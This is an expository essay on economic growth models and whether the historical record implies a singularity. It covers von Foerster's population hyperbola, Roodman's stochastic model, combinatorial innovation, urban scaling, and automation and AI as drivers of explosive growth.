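Davidson expects the existing equations to give slower growth in income per person for the rest of this century. The United Nations projects that population growth will slow considerably, and in Jones's version of the model, the growth of research effort eventually slows with it.

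## Does the historical record follow a hyperbola?

Researchers had fitted a hyperbola to world population long before Kremer supplied an economic mechanism for one. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding makes survival harder for most species, but that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their best fit was

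N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The power is so close to one that the growth rate is nearly proportional to population, as in Kremer's simplest model. The typical error was about 7%. The date in the formula, 2026.87, falls on Friday 13 November 2026, and von Foerster and his colleagues called it "doomsday", evidently with some humour. They gave it a margin of error of 5.5 years. They also calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence of his time, and Charlemagne to within 300.

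*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted in October 2026 that the date was a month away and world population was still finite. The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
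| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| October 2026 | 1,400 | 8.3 |

Population stayed above the forecast for three decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that it was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Current figures put population about level with the forecast by then, and below it ever since.

Growth rates showed the break much earlier. The formula implies growth of 2.1% a year in 1980, when the actual rate was 1.8% and falling. In Kremer's simplest model, the number of years left before infinity is one divided by the annual growth rate. The 1968 peak of 2.1% therefore implied a date of 2016. In 2019, when Roodman put growth at half the peak, the implied date was about 2114. It had moved almost two years later for every year that passed.

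The margin of 5.5 years measures how much the scatter in the population estimates could shift the date if the formula stayed true. It doesn't include the chance that people would start having fewer children.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette's 2001 paper, which treats a singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, put the date at 2052, plus or minus 10 years, for both population and economic output. One version of their fit adds an oscillation to the hyperbola. In outline,

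N = C (T − t)^(−m) [1 + d cos(ω log(T − t) + θ)].

Since the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left until T, each cycle is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio. If the ratio were one half and T were 2052, the crests might fall in 1252, 1652, 1852 and 1952. This lets the curve follow some of history's booms and setbacks, which a plain hyperbola misses. But d, ω and θ are three more numbers to adjust, so the fit was bound to improve. A few dozen rough estimates are also weak evidence for such a pattern.

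Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They suggested that the world had already entered the transition to a new regime, about 80 years before the singular date. They thus counted faster growth as support for the hyperbola and slower growth as a sign that its end was near, which leaves little that could count against it.

### Steps instead of a curve

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson instead fitted two million years of world output with a sequence of exponential growth modes, and found that a hyperbola fitted worse. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode, and it doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Each new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows so much faster than the old one that it eventually dominates.

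The industrial mode on its own has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of almost 12% a year. The world economy has never grown that fast. By Roodman's figures, it took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson's fit allows for this slower growth because industry blends gradually with farming, so total growth is still rising toward the industrial rate.

The modes' better fit isn't surprising, because they have more adjustable numbers. Each mode has its own starting size and growth rate, so three modes have at least six, while a plain hyperbola has three. The better fit is some evidence for the steps, but less than it would be if the two descriptions were equally flexible.

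The two descriptions are also more alike than they look. Farming economies grew about 246 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies about 144 times as fast as farming ones. If a further mode arrived with a similar ratio, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson suggested a doubling time measured in days, though two past ratios are very little to extrapolate from. If such modes kept coming, each lasting nine doublings and growing 150 times as fast as the one before, the industrial mode would last 57 years and all later modes combined would take less than five months. As Roodman also observed, an endless series of exponential modes like this would therefore end in a singularity.

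The starting points of the steps in a staircase of this kind follow a hyperbola. But growth within each step is steady, and one can't tell from the size of the economy when the next step will begin.

### Where the long-run figures come from

Hanson relied mainly on the economist Brad De Long's world output series, and Johansen and Sornette used the same series. They therefore disagreed about the shape of the same data, which had problems. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his study for Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) worked out how De Long had constructed the series.

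De Long started from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person since 1820. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long applied that relationship to population growth in earlier periods, back to one million BC. His ancient incomes are therefore derived from population growth, using a relationship from the period when incomes were escaping from Malthusian limits. He also added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, which raises growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year in those two centuries only. Roodman objected that goods had improved before 1800 as well, and left the adjustment out.

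Roodman's own series multiplies population by income per person. It begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, or $1.6 billion in total, in 1990 dollars. For the years 1, 1000 and 1500, he used Maddison's incomes of $467, $453 and $566. Between those dates, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. This assumption moves income in the wrong direction after the Black Death. Survivors in Europe probably became richer, but average world income in the series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

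Income per person changes so little before 1500 that nearly all of the movement in early output comes from population. Roodman took his population figures from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which Guinnane criticised. Other published population totals rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but they are not independent of one another.

Estimates for earlier dates can even contain arithmetic errors. For the period between one million and 500,000 years ago, Hanson preferred an estimate of half a million people from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that the area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed there was an error.

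### A hyperbola with chance in it

Von Foerster and his colleagues drew a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. But a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which in a feedback loop affects all later growth. Roodman wanted a model in which such events have lasting consequences. The gaps in his data ranged from 5,000 years at the start to nine years at the end, and an equation that describes growth at each moment can handle gaps of any length. He also hoped that including chance would make reaching infinity possible but not inevitable.

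In the notation used so far, his equation for world output Y is

dY = (sY^(1+b) + δY) dt + σY^(1+b/2) dW.

The first term is the power law, where s is the strength of reinvestment. The second term represents steady losses, such as forgotten skills, if δ is negative. In the last term, dW is a small random shock, up or down, at each instant, and σ sets the general size of the shocks.

Let X = Y^(−b). X shrinks as output grows and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. Without losses or shocks, X falls in a straight line, and the blow-up date is where the line meets zero. With shocks, X departs from the straight line and reaches zero sooner in some histories and later in others. Roodman gave the shock term its particular power of Y because this makes the equation solvable. As a result, b controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, so the model may give a wrong estimate of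 how random history has been.

His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%. The table shows how the estimate and the median date of infinity change with the data.

| Data | b | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with the earliest figures cut by 63% and later ones by less | 0.49 | 2050 |
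| The same, with the earliest figures raised 2.7-fold and later ones by less | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World output from one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output from one million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

All of these values are well above zero. The results hardly change if every ancient figure is too high or too low by a similar proportion. These checks don't cover errors that go in different directions at different dates, which could create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one.

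Even with chance included, the fitted model gives a probability of only about 1 in 10^69 that output, starting from its 2019 level, never becomes infinite. Roodman reports a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. That range is the uncertainty in the estimated median, assuming the equation is right, and not the spread of dates across possible histories. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC vary far more. Of twenty, one reached infinity by 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000.

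The starting date of the data affects the model's account of the past more than its forecast of the future. When Roodman started in one million BC, losses usually outweighed growth. The fitted model gave early humans a 97.8% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories did. Roodman suggested that we may be living in one of the rare histories that took off, since nobody would be studying growth in the others. He also suggested that the equation may be too simple to cover the time before language, when skills could not spread as they do now. He preferred to start in 10,000 BC partly for this second reason.

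He also used the estimate to calculate φ in the idea production function. If research effort is proportional to world output and λ = 1, b = 0.55 implies that φ is about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. At that value, ideas get harder to find, and growth accelerates because the expanding economy lets people spend more and more on research.

### Recent growth is too slow for the curve

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then simulating the next interval. If the model were right, the actual outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations, with no pattern from one to the next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included the start of the Industrial Revolution. The four outcomes since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

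With b = 0.55 and 28 years left, the formula for the time to infinity implies that output should have been growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of only 3.7% a year. The equation's forecast is based on the size of the economy and doesn't take its recent growth rate into account. If growth started at 3.7% in 2019 and accelerated with the same exponent, output would reach infinity in about 2068.

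Roodman's median forecast date for infinity was 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. Infinity was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. With De Long's series up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has passed.

The model does even worse with income per person. That series accelerates so suddenly that the best fit has an exponent b of about 1.7, and the median simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BC. Roodman had expected trouble with this series because income per person depends on at least two quantities, output and population, which one equation can't track separately.

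He did not conclude that the long acceleration is over. Growth has slowed before and then recovered, and he thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries is harder to explain. In models like Jones's, steady growth depends on steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. This is a fair puzzle, but the lack of a simple explanation for steady growth is not much evidence that growth will stop being steady.

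### When the explosion uses up its resources

Roodman used a separate simulation, without random shocks, to study what happens if growth damages something the economy needs. In it, technology, capital, population and skills all grow by reinvestment, and output also depends on a stock of natural resources. With that stock fixed, the simulated economy nearly stagnates for many centuries and then explodes.

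He next let the resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year while production depleted them in proportion to output. While output is small, the resources slowly increase, which makes the take-off happen about 1,000 years earlier. As output shoots up, depletion exceeds renewal, the resources collapse, and output falls to zero with them.

The rates in this simulation are illustrations, not estimates, and nobody in it responds to the approaching shortage by conserving the resource or finding a substitute, as a real society might. The collapse is therefore not a forecast. But it does show that a model can accelerate in this way and end at zero, which answers the economists who reject every accelerating model for ending in infinity. Roodman also reads his own results loosely, taking the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests and could break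 away from its present path in either direction.

### One long acceleration or a few jumps?

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* contrasts the single long acceleration with a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. These jumps can look like a smooth hyperbola because the data between them are so poor.

The usual graph makes this easy to overlook. In Roodman's version, both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one counts the years left until 2047. World output since 10,000 BC then follows a nearly straight line, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small deviations. But the 119 years from 1900 to 2019 take up almost as much of the axis as the ten thousand years before AD 1. A millennium of ancient growth takes up only a short stretch of the line, where a large error in the growth rate is barely visible.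 The date of 2047 also comes from fitting the same data.

Comparing growth rates directly is more revealing. A smooth hyperbola with b = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that output grew by about 0.07% a year between 1000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.12% a year over the next thousand years. In the figures Roodman used, it grew by 0.13% a year in the first period and 0.04% in the second. Growth therefore fell to about a third of its earlier rate, when the hyperbola implies it should have risen by about two-thirds. Guinnane's account of the atlas suggests that its total for AD 1 may be too low, in which case the mismatch is even worse.

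In Roodman's model, the slow millennium can be explained as a run of bad luck, and the fall of Rome makes that plausible. Most of the actual series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulated histories, but he chose the parameters to match that one series, so the fit isn't independent confirmation. The three unusually high results in a row in the 19th century are also hard to explain as luck, and are what one would expect if the Industrial Revolution changed the rule governing growth.

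Roodman replied to Garfinkel that any b above zero is enough for a singularity, but this leaves open whether growth rose continuously or in episodes. A positive b fitted across several jumps would look much like a positive b within each period. In his technical paper, Roodman also appeals to simplicity, as he thinks one should hesitate to declare a complete break with the past when a single rule covers most of it. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating pattern to argue that this century may be the most important in history, responded to the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess was that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit, though he was far from confident.

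Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted hyperbolas to world population from 1000 to 2020 and to total output from 700 to 2018. They found that population varies roughly as 1/(T − t) and output as the square of that. The square corresponds to b = 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate, but both estimates cover much the same history, so their agreement adds little evidence. A hyperbola can also fit a thousand years of population totals well even though the growth rate halved in the last fifty years, just as von Foerster's predicted totals stayed close to the actual ones until the 1990s.

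The same paper also looks at the number of United States patents, which is closer to a measure of knowledge itself. That number rose very fast until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since. Patents are an imperfect measure because they differ in importance and patent law has changed. Still, this series does not show the continually rising growth rate that a hyperbola requires.

A series of jumps in the growth rate seems to describe the record at least as well as a hyperbola, but has different implications for the next century. Each decade of steady growth is evidence against a hyperbola, and that evidence has been building up since about 1960. If growth comes in jumps, long periods of steady growth are normal and do not rule out another acceleration. But its date could not be predicted from the record, because two or three past transitions are too few to show how long steady growth usually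 lasts. Judging whether another jump is likely would require knowing what caused the earlier ones and whether anything similar could happen again.

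## Where could increasing returns to knowledge come from?

In Moravec's model of computers, returns increase because improvements multiply one another. In Kremer's model of farmers, they increase because more food supports more inventors. Neither mechanism explains how people arrive at new ideas. One more general explanation starts from the number of ways to combine existing ideas, and another starts from the number of contacts among people.

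Many inventions combine existing ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of Edison, who planned a network for lighting homes by combining his light bulb with the system already used to distribute gas.

A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2^n subsets. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, while twenty make 190 pairs and about a million subsets. If a fixed share of all pairs led to a new idea each year, dn/dt would be nearly proportional to n², and the number of ideas would follow a hyperbola. Kurzweil's growth rate of n log n rises more slowly than the number of pairs and does not produce a singularity.

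### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". In 2018 Roger Koppl, Kauffman and others turned this idea into an equation for the number of items, n, which can stand for tools, goods or ideas. In the form used by Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, the number of items after the next step is

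(1 − μ)n + α₂C(n, 2) + α₃C(n, 3) + ... + αₙC(n, n).

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new in one step, and μ is the share of existing items that disappear. If every combination produces something new and nothing disappears, two items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38.

With lower success rates, the number of items grows slowly for a long time before it takes off. If 1% of combinations work in each step, the third item takes about 51 steps to arrive in a continuous version of the equation, because two items have only one combination. The fourth takes another 15 steps and the fifth another 6. The number of items then goes from five to infinity in about five more steps. Each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, because it can replace an item in any existing one, so the next wait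 is at most half as long. When time moves in separate steps, the number of items always stays finite, but in a simulation by Cortês and colleagues it passes ten billion after 85 steps.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, modelled items that appear and disappear at random. They proved that if nothing disappears and some combinations of two or more items can produce new ones, the number of items, n, becomes infinite in finite time with probability one. If new items appear at the rate λₙ, the average wait for the next is 1/λₙ, and the average time to infinity is the sum of these waits, which is the discrete version of the blow-up integral.

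Their example starts with ten items. Each item produces a new one at a rate of 1% per unit of time. Combinations of items also produce new ones, but each added component makes a combination a hundred times less productive. The number of items reaches infinity after 241.7 units on average. By the same calculation, growth from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 units, and the rest takes about 47. When existing items also disappear at a rate of 1%, the process always ends in either explosion or extinction. Seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out.

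Large combinations contribute less to these results than one might expect from the equation. If subsets of every size are equally likely to work, the growth rate is exponential in the number of items, and Bellina and colleagues show that the solution has a logarithmic singularity. With a 1% success rate, there would be only about 27 items a millionth of a time step before the singularity. Such an equation can't describe a gradual rise to the billions of different goods that exist today.

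Cortês and colleagues also tried a version in which each extra component divides the success rate by a. With a = 1,000 and two items at the start, the blow-up came after 1,392 steps, compared with 1,386 for an equation that counts only pairs. So when large combinations are rare enough, the adjacent possible behaves almost exactly like a power law with an exponent of 2.

The equation also gives every combination a new chance to succeed at each step, even if it has failed many times. That might suit biological mutations, but a useless pair of ideas usually stays useless. An example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* tests each pair only once. It starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of the 4,950 pairs are viable, which gives 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which give 61 more, and so on.

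Combining ideas doesn't by itself guarantee continued growth, because the outcome depends heavily on the starting number. A new idea added to a stock of n makes n new pairs, and 1% of them work, so each new idea leads to more than one further idea only if n is above 100. If people start with 40 ideas instead, they run out of untested pairs at about 55 ideas.

Steel and colleagues think the long flat stretch and sudden rise fit the history of world output and of tools, which went from perhaps a dozen kinds 2.6 million years ago to billions now. But an ordinary exponential also looks flat and then steep on a linear scale. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off rise in the rate of innovation over a century or two could also explain the output curve. A variant by Cortês and colleagues, where single items often inspire improved versions of themselves but combinations rarely work, is even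 harder to test because growth is exponential for about 200 steps and then explodes with no warning.

### More ideas than anyone can test

In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from combinations of ideas. He argued that their number grows so fast that it soon stops limiting growth, which then depends on how many combinations people can develop and test. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds it somewhat disappointing that combinations play almost no part in setting the growth rate in this model.

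The pair-counting example shows why. In the next table, 1% of tested pairs always work, but the number of tests per period differs.

| Period | Ideas if people test every new pair | Ideas with at most 10,000 tests | Ideas with at most 50 tests per existing idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 4 | 606 | 410 | 472 |
| 6 | about 19,000 | 610 | 1,063 |
| 8 | over 15 billion | 810 | 2,392 |

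In the first two periods, there are too few pairs for the limits to matter. After that, a fixed number of tests per period gives a fixed number of new ideas, so growth is linear. If the number of tests rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, growth is exponential.

Weitzman's model works like the last column. Once candidates are plentiful, each successful idea costs about the same amount, c, to develop. If people spend a share s of output on research, and output is proportional to A once capital has caught up, then

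dA/dt = (s/c)A.

This makes growth exponential, but the result depends on the assumption about output. If research spending rose as A^1.2, the same limit on testing would give an exponent of 1.2 and a singularity. So limited testing removes the increasing returns that come from counting combinations, but not those that come from a growing research budget. Kremer's loop, for example, could still reach a singularity, because the number of people available to test ideas rises faster than A.

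### The best of many recipes

Most combinations are worthless, which is another reason to doubt the explosive count. At one of Paul Romer's early seminars, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones builds this into a model in which a recipe is any subset of n ingredients, so there are 2^n recipes. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and producers use only the best recipe found so far. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best is about 1/K, whatever the distribution.

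Suppose half of all recipes have a quality above 1, a quarter above 2, an eighth above 3, and so on. About one recipe in 1,024 then has a quality above 10, so the best of 1,024 recipes is likely to be close to 10.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Approximate quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 million | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 40 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 80 |

Doubling the best quality requires squaring the number of recipes, which is what doubling the number of ingredients does. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, quality also grows by 2% a year, because the rarity of good recipes cancels out the rapid growth in combinations.

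This cancellation depends on how quickly good recipes become rare, that is, on the upper tail of the distribution. The next table assumes that the number of ingredients grows exponentially.

| Distribution of quality | Effect on the best quality when ingredients double | Path over time |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | rises by a fixed amount | straight line |
| normal | × 1.41 | exponential |
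| exponential, as in the example | × 2 | exponential |
| lognormal | raised to the power 1.41 | double exponential |
| Pareto (thick tail) | squared | double exponential |

None of these paths reaches infinity in finite time. In Jones's model, the ingredients come from an idea production function with φ below one, and their number grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. If research effort instead rose in proportion to quality, the exponent on n in the thin-tailed example would be φ + λ, and a sum above one would make the model reach infinity in finite time.

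The model makes the very generous assumption that researchers who add an ingredient learn the productivity of every new recipe that contains it. At 2% growth, it takes 35 years to go from 20 ingredients to 40. In that time the number of recipes rises about a million-fold, while the number of researchers may only double. If the number of recipes they could test grew only exponentially, thin-tailed draws would give linear growth in quality. The economist Samuel Kortum's 1997 model has this slower growth in draws and requires a Pareto tail to get exponential growth.

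Jones offers a way to choose between the two models. With a Pareto tail, each improvement is large, so a constant number of valuable new ideas per year is enough for steady growth. With a thin tail, improvements are small, so the number of valuable new ideas per year has to keep rising. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours the thin tail. But this evidence is about the size of improvements and doesn't show that anyone can evaluate 2^n recipes.

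There is better evidence that combinations matter. In a study that Jones cites, Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades. More than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

### What sorting costs do to the blow-up

Some models write the cost of sorting ideas into the growth equation. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, subtracts a term for work such as peer review, building prototypes and meeting regulations. With constant research effort, the equation is

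dA/dt = cA^φ − κA^θ,

where θ measures how fast the cost rises with the stock of knowledge. If θ is greater than φ, the cost eventually catches up and knowledge levels off. Tritsaris states that knowledge becomes infinite in finite time whenever φ is greater than θ, but this leaves out two conditions. The exponent φ must also be above one, and knowledge must start above the level at which the two terms are equal. Below that level it shrinks, as in the earlier example in which people forget 1% of the stock each year. Since the paper restricts φ to values between zero and one, its own model can't blow up while research effort stays constant.

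If φ = 1.5, c = 0.02, κ = 0.01 and A starts at 1, the κ term delays the blow-up from year 100 to year 139 when θ = 1. When θ = 2, A levels off at 4.

Subtracting the effort from knowledge itself is also odd, because reviewing a new drug takes up researchers' time but doesn't usually destroy what they already know. Suppose instead that the effort needed for each usable idea rises as A^θ. New knowledge per year is then proportional to A^(φ−θ), and a blow-up requires φ to exceed θ by more than one, which is a much stricter condition. With φ = 1.5, even θ = 0.5 is enough to reduce growth to an exponential.

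New ideas per year equal the number of tests multiplied by the share that succeed. If the number of researchers is fixed, a blow-up under a power law requires that product to rise faster than in proportion to A, so existing knowledge must make testing much quicker or make researchers much better at choosing what to test. More candidates don't help when most of the existing ones are still untested. Jones notes that Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, who also model research as combination, prevent explosive growth by assuming that the response of new ideas to additional combinations eventually falls to zero.

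The choice of what to test also depends on incentives. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms decide how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant ideas are harder to combine but give larger advances when they succeed. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so each successful firm loses its monopoly sooner. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms may first attempt more radical combinations and then, beyond some point, choose safer ones. Knowledge growth can keep rising because innovations come more often, or it can rise and then fall. A larger set of feasible combinations therefore doesn't guarantee faster growth, even when a technology makes the set easier to search.

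### Contact among people

The same counting applies to people. A city of P people has about P²/2 possible pairs, and although nobody meets everyone, residents of large cities may exchange more ideas than residents of small ones. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that several kinds of urban output follow

Y = Y₀P^(1+b)

with b above zero. Across metropolitan areas in the United States, b was about 0.27 for new patents and 0.12 for wages. A city twice as large therefore had about 21% more patents per person and paid about 9% more per person in wages.

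They turned this into a growth equation by dividing a city's output between two uses. Each existing resident needs R a year, and each additional resident costs E:

dP/dt = (Y₀/E)P^(1+b) − (R/E)P.

This has the same form as Tritsaris's equation with θ = 1. If b is above zero and the city is already growing, its population becomes infinite after

T = log(1 + m/g)/(bm),

where g is the current growth rate and m is R/E. With b = 0.15, g = 2% and m = 5% a year, that takes about 167 years.

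A real city would run short of some resource before reaching the singularity. Bettencourt and his colleagues argued that growth then stalls and the city may collapse, unless a major innovation changes the constants in the equation and in effect starts a new cycle of growth. Each new cycle starts with a larger population and so approaches its singularity sooner, which means innovations have to arrive faster and faster. Sandberg classes this as a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both the benefits and the instability until the system has to change.

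As with Hanson's growth modes, an endless series of resets doesn't avoid the singularity. Suppose that maintenance is negligible, each cycle makes the city ten times larger, and the constants return to their old values after each cycle. With b = 0.15, each cycle is 29% shorter than the one before. If the first lasts 50 years, all the later cycles together last about 121, so the city would need infinitely many major innovations within about 171 years.

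Critics have questioned the measured exponents. In a 2015 study, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many ways. Most of the quantities they examined rose roughly in proportion to population. For the rest, the exponent varied considerably with the choice of boundary. This matters because the argument requires b to be above zero.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a different problem in 2011. Large cities have more of nearly everything, so a graph of total output against population looks straight even if size barely predicts output per person. He found that output per person varied widely among American cities of similar size, and that a logarithmic curve fitted about as well as a power law. As with the value of a network, a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a power law with such a small exponent. With a logarithm, the growth equation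 gives a double exponential instead of a singularity.

Even if the exponent is correct, it describes differences between cities at one time, and a whole country may not follow the same pattern as it grows. If inventors move from small towns to large cities, patents per person will rise with city size even if the country produces no more inventions than before. The growth equation also implies that large cities grow faster than small ones with the same constants, but economists have generally found little relation between a city's size and its growth rate.

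## What happens when machines replace people in production and research?

Since birth rates fell, more output has no longer led to more people who might find new ideas. But people can also turn output into machines that help with research. If machines do enough of the research, growth can accelerate even with a constant population.

### Capital in place of population

Let K be the stock of capital, which includes machines, buildings and computers. With a fixed number of researchers, suppose that

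dA/dt = B K^κ A^φ,

where B is a constant and κ measures how much research depends on capital. If κ = 0.5, four times as much capital produces new knowledge twice as fast. People save a fixed share s of output and invest it, so that

dK/dt = s K^α (AL)^(1−α).

Here L is the number of workers, which is also fixed, and α is capital's share of income, often about a third.

To find out whether these equations blow up, try a solution in which both quantities become infinite at the same date T:

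A ∝ 1/(T − t)^p, K ∝ 1/(T − t)^q.

The rate of change of such a quantity has the same form, with the power raised by one. The two sides of each equation can therefore match only if

p + 1 = κq + φp,

q + 1 = αq + (1 − α)p.

The second line gives q = p − 1/(1 − α). Substituting this into the first gives

p = (1 + κ/(1 − α)) / (φ + κ − 1).

The numerator is positive, so p is positive only if φ + κ is above one. (When φ alone is above one, knowledge becomes infinite even without new capital.) Sandberg gives the same condition for a model of this kind and notes that capital and past innovation can together cause an explosion that neither could cause alone.

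For example, if α = 1/3, φ = 0.75 and κ = 0.5, then p = 7 and the overall exponent on A is 1 + 1/p, or about 1.14. The exponent would be 1.25 if capital kept pace with knowledge, but capital falls behind because it takes time to build. If φ + κ = 1, growth is exponential. If the sum is less than one, the growth rate falls toward zero unless the population grows.

### Automation, one task at a time

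The exponents α and κ need not stay constant. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has been going on for at least 200 years. They start from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which production consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and automating a task means that a machine can do it instead. In the simplest version,

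Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where α is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology grows at a rate g, income per person grows at g/(1 − α), because better technology also pays for more machines. Raising α from one-third to two-thirds would double the growth rate.

In this version technology multiplies all output, and capital eventually follows A^(1/(1−α)). If κ is the share of research tasks that machines do, the condition for a blow-up becomes

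φ + κ/(1 − α) > 1.

The table shows how much machines must do if they have the same share of tasks in production and in research.

| φ | Machines' share of tasks needed for a blow-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 1/3 |
| 0 | more than 1/2 |
| −1 | more than 2/3 |
| −2 | more than 3/4 |

So output could become infinite while people were still doing a quarter of all tasks or more. (Charles Jones later marked a step in the published proof of this result as wrong, and credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.)

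Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek adopt these terms in their survey of growth models, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, which also covers models where AI raises the growth rate once and for all or lowers it.

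Automating all of production, but not research, gives a Type I explosion. Output is then Y = AK, and capital grows at sA minus the rate at which it wears out. Suppose people invest 20% of output (s = 0.2), capital wears out by 5% a year, each unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year (A = 0.4), and technology grows by 1% a year. Output growth starts at 4%. After 70 years technology has doubled and growth is 12%, and after 140 years it is 28%. Output follows a double exponential because technology keeps growing at 1% a year however rich the economy gets.

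If machines instead do all of the research while people make all of the goods, κ is one and α is zero. A Type II explosion then occurs if φ > 0. When φ is zero or negative, even fully automated research doesn't cause an explosion, because ideas get harder to find too quickly. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may improve the fishermen but doesn't change what is in the pond.

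That objection is much weaker if machines do everything. Capital then grows exponentially even with constant technology, and faster as technology improves. Combining dK/dt = sAK with dA/dt = BKA^φ gives

dA/dt ≈ (s/(2 − φ)) A²

once A is large, for any φ below 2. A strongly negative φ makes the coefficient smaller and the date later, but the exponent is still 2. Harder ideas can't prevent the singularity in this model unless the pond eventually runs out of fish altogether.

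### Why one scarce input can hold back the rest

Zeira's formula makes it easy to replace one input with another, since enough capital can make up for any shortage of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily this happens. For two equally weighted inputs, X₁ and X₂, economists usually write output as

Y = (½X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ = 0.5, this simplifies to

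Y = 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂),

which is also the formula for average speed over two stretches of road of equal length. A driver who covers the first stretch in no time still needs as long as before for the second, so the average speed only doubles.

| X₁ (X₂ stays at 1) | Output if σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
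| infinite | 2 | infinite | infinite |

Doubling one input has nearly the same effect in all three columns, so we can learn little about σ from moderate improvements. But an unlimited supply of one input makes output infinite if σ is one or more, and only doubles it if σ is 0.5.

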